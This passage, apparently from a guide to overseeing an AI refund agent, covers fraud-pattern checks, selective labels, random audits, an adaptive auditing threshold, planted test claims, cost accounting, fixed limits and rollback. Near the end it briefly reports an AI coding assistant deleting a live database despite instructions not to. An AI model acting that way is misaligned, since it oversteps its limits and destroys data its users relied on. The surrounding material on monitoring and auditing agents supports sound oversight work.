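Staff can look for patterns in the log that suggest people are exploiting the rules, but each of these has innocent explanations:

| Pattern | Possible abuse | Innocent explanation | How to check |
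|---|---|---|---|
| Claims bunch just under a limit | Customers have worked out the limit | A popular product sells for $199 | Change the limit for a random group and see whether the bunch moves |
| A trusted tier suddenly grows | Someone is building accounts in bulk, or an employee is marking them as established | Orders from a holiday sale have just passed their return date | Compare the growth with sales and with rule changes |
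| Refunds follow soon after promotion | People are spending the trust they built up | Customers earn promotion by ordering, and recent orders are the ones that go missing | Compare with similar customers who narrowly missed promotion |
| The same customer keeps citing deadlines | He has learned that it helps | He buys presents, or the courier is often late on his street | Check the order dates and the courier's record |

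Most customers who match such a pattern will be honest. Suppose 30 per cent of wrongful claims from established accounts come soon after a promotion, compared with 2 per cent of honest ones (invented figures). The pattern is 15 times as common among wrongful claims, but only 0.5 per cent of claims from these accounts are wrongful, so about 93 of every 100 claims that match it are honest. A match is therefore a good reason for staff to review the claim or the rule, but not to refuse the claim.

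### Outcomes known only for reviewed claims

Review records leave out the claims that the agent paid by itself, and those are mostly the smaller and less suspicious ones. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes it as

Y = Z × Y*

where Y* is the true outcome (1 for a wrongful claim), Z is 1 if somebody checked and 0 if nobody did, and Y is what ends up in the records. An unchecked wrongful claim gets a zero, just like an honest one.

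If the retailer estimates p from reviewed claims alone, the figure is too high for established accounts, because reviewers see the worst of their claims. If it counts every unreviewed claim as honest, the figure is too low. The second mistake is more dangerous because the low figure leads the retailer to raise the limit, so reviewers see fewer claims and the recorded fraud rate falls further.

Insurers have the same difficulty, since they usually establish fraud only in claims they investigate. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that always investigates the claims its model rates most suspicious. Their results suggest that such a model may never learn the true pattern of fraud, however many claims it processes. When they instead picked claims at random, giving more suspicious claims a higher chance of being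 picked, the model appeared to learn the pattern correctly.

The same idea works for the retailer's random audits of paid claims. If an audit finds a wrongful refund that had a one in six chance of being selected, it counts as six wrongful refunds in the estimate, because there were probably five more like it that nobody checked. Staff can audit large refunds more often than small ones, as long as the log records each refund's chance of selection.

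Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, turn such spot checks into a rule that adjusts itself. It applies to decisions that an expert can correct before they take effect. Each decision comes with a confidence score. Below a threshold τ, an expert always checks it, and above τ the expert checks it with a small probability γ. After each decision the threshold moves by

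η × (1 − π − α) × e × H / π

Here π is the probability that the expert would check this decision, H is 1 if the expert checked it, e is 1 if the decision was wrong, α is the share of errors that the deployer is willing to miss, and η sets the step size. When a spot check finds an error, τ goes up and the expert sees more decisions. When the expert finds an error below the threshold, τ goes down slightly.

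They prove that the share of errors that escape differs from α by no more than

(1/η + 1/γ) / N

where N is the expected number of errors so far. The proof needs no assumptions about how errors arise, which suits a retailer whose customers adapt. But the guarantee takes a long time to become useful when errors are rare. With 3,000 claims a month and 0.5 per cent of them wrongful, N is 15 after a month. If η is 0.1 and γ is one in six, the bound is 16/15, which is more than 100 per cent and rules nothing out. After a year it is about 9 percentage points. The method also assumes that the expert recognises every error, while the retailer's reviewers miss a quarter of them.

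Random audits can't reveal the quarter of false claims that reviewers miss. To measure that share, the retailer needs to plant test cases, which are false claims invented by its own staff. If reviewers catch 30 of 40, then q, the share of false claims they catch, is about 75 per cent, give or take about 13 points. AWS's design also plants cases in live traffic, and keeps their results out of its ordinary performance figures. Planted cases only measure how well reviewers catch the kinds of lies that staff thought of, and reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases.

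### The account for one month

The audits also show whether the scheme is making money. Under the earlier, more generous rule, the agent pays established accounts up to $1,000 regardless of the profit they have brought in. Suppose these accounts make 3,000 claims between $200 and $1,000 in a month, averaging $400. A fixed limit of $200 for everyone would send all these claims to a reviewer at $6 each, so the more generous rule saves $18,000 in review costs.

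But the retailer pays some wrongful refunds that a reviewer would have caught. If 0.5 per cent of the 3,000 refunds are wrongful and a reviewer would have caught 75 per cent of those, then at $400 each they cost 3,000 × 0.005 × 0.75 × $400 = $4,500. The retailer also audits 500 of the paid refunds, again at $6 each, and recovers nothing from the wrongful ones it finds. These figures, like the retailer's others, are invented.

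| | 0.5% wrongful | 1.67% wrongful | 3% wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews saved | $18,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Wrongful refunds that review would have caught | −$4,500 | −$15,000 | −$27,000 |
| Audits | −$3,000 | −$3,000 | −$3,000 |
| Result before staff and upkeep | $10,500 | $0 | −$12,000 |
| Wrongful refunds the audits find | about 2 | about 6 | about 11 |

Without audits, the retailer would see a saving of $18,000 every month in all three columns.

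In a good month, the audits cost $3,000 and find only two wrongful refunds, but they also help the retailer detect a rise in the rate. Suppose the retailer investigates whenever the audits find six or more. At a wrongful-refund rate of 0.5 per cent, chance alone would prompt an investigation in about 1 per cent of months. At a rate of 3 per cent, the retailer would fail to investigate in about 3 per cent of months. The audits are much less informative near the break-even point, where they would prompt an investigation only about 60 per cent of the time. Combining several months of results would give a clearer picture.

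If the retailer cut the audits to 100, it would save $2,400 but expect to find 0.4 wrongful refunds in a good month and 2.3 in a bad one. It would find no wrongful refunds in about a tenth of the bad months.

The same figures show the cost of the stricter rule, which limits an account to $200 plus the profit it has brought in. Each claim that this rule sends back to a reviewer costs $6 and, if 0.5 per cent of claims are wrongful, saves an average of only $1.50. If the rule sends back half of the 3,000 claims, the retailer pays a net $6,750 a month to discourage people from building accounts. That is a low price if it keeps the wrongful rate from reaching 3 per cent, but a high one if nobody would have built accounts anyway.

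### When a fixed limit does better

A fixed limit needs no tiers, and nobody has to check whether last year's estimate of p still holds. Service companies already do something similar. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a test of complaint handling developed with people from the hospitality industry, gives every agent a goodwill limit of $200 per case to approximate the authority of frontline staff. This suggests that fixed limits are familiar, but it doesn't show that they lose less money than tiered ones.

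The easiest thing for a retailer to check is whether it has enough claims to justify the scheme. At 0.5 per cent wrongful, the contextual rule saves $4.50 per claim. Audits cost $3,000 a month, and suppose staff time to maintain the rules costs another $6,000. The retailer then needs 2,000 claims a month to break even, and with 3,000 it saves a net $4,500 a month. A shop with 300 claims would save $1,350 and spend $9,000. It could do fewer audits, but 50 a month would find only about one wrongful refund even at a rate of 3 per cent, too few to tell reliably whether the scheme was failing.

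Stale signals have a similar effect. Customers can dispute a card payment weeks after an order, and a thief may use an account for some time before its owner notices. Suppose some accounts in the established tier behave like new ones, with 4 per cent of their claims wrongful. Once the $6,000 for staff is included, the scheme breaks even at an overall wrongful-claim rate of 1 per cent, which it reaches when about one in seven accounts is in the wrong tier.

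A fixed limit is also better in a third case, when nobody is responsible for the scheme. If the rate rises to 3 per cent and no one looks at the audits for six months, the retailer loses $72,000, about as much as the scheme earns in seven good months before staff costs. The rule therefore needs a named owner with the authority to lower limits the same day. AWS's *Build trust through identity, guardrails, and observability* recommends a governance board that reviews agents' policies and approves changes to what they can do. A shop with one refund agent probably doesn't need a board. It could instead give the rule an expiry date, so that the limit returns to $200 for everybody unless the owner has signed off the latest audit.

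The fixed limit doesn't have to be $200, either. If half of all claims came from new accounts and half from established ones, the average rate would be 2.25 per cent and the formula would give a single limit of about $356. That would be too high for new accounts and too low for established ones, but it might achieve a fair part of the saving with almost none of the upkeep. The retailer should compare any contextual scheme with the best fixed limit it can find, because its current limit may just be badly set.

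### Maintenance and rollback in practice

There is little evidence from companies that run such schemes. AWS claims in a post about public benefits that most live systems stay for a long time at a middle stage in which people supervise the agent. It gives no data, but if the claim is right, many deployers find it hard to collect enough evidence to loosen control, or don't think it worth the effort. Failures are better documented than upkeep. Rabanser and colleagues mention that an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They point out that such agents had seemed capable in internal assessments.

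In AWS's design, when the system demotes an agent for a low safety score, it also restores the agent's last version that passed its release tests. It isn't clear how often restoring the older version fixes the problem.

Restoring the previous version of a refund rule often isn't enough. If version 14 contains a mistake, going back to version 13 removes it. But if fraudsters have learned to build accounts, version 13 may be just as easy to exploit, and the retailer should fall back to the fixed limit until it has measured p again. Neither step recovers money that the agent has already paid. The refund totals must also carry over, or every customer would start again with a full exposure cap. The retailer can practise the switch on a quiet day and time it. If 3 per cent of refunds are wrongful, each day of delay costs about $400.
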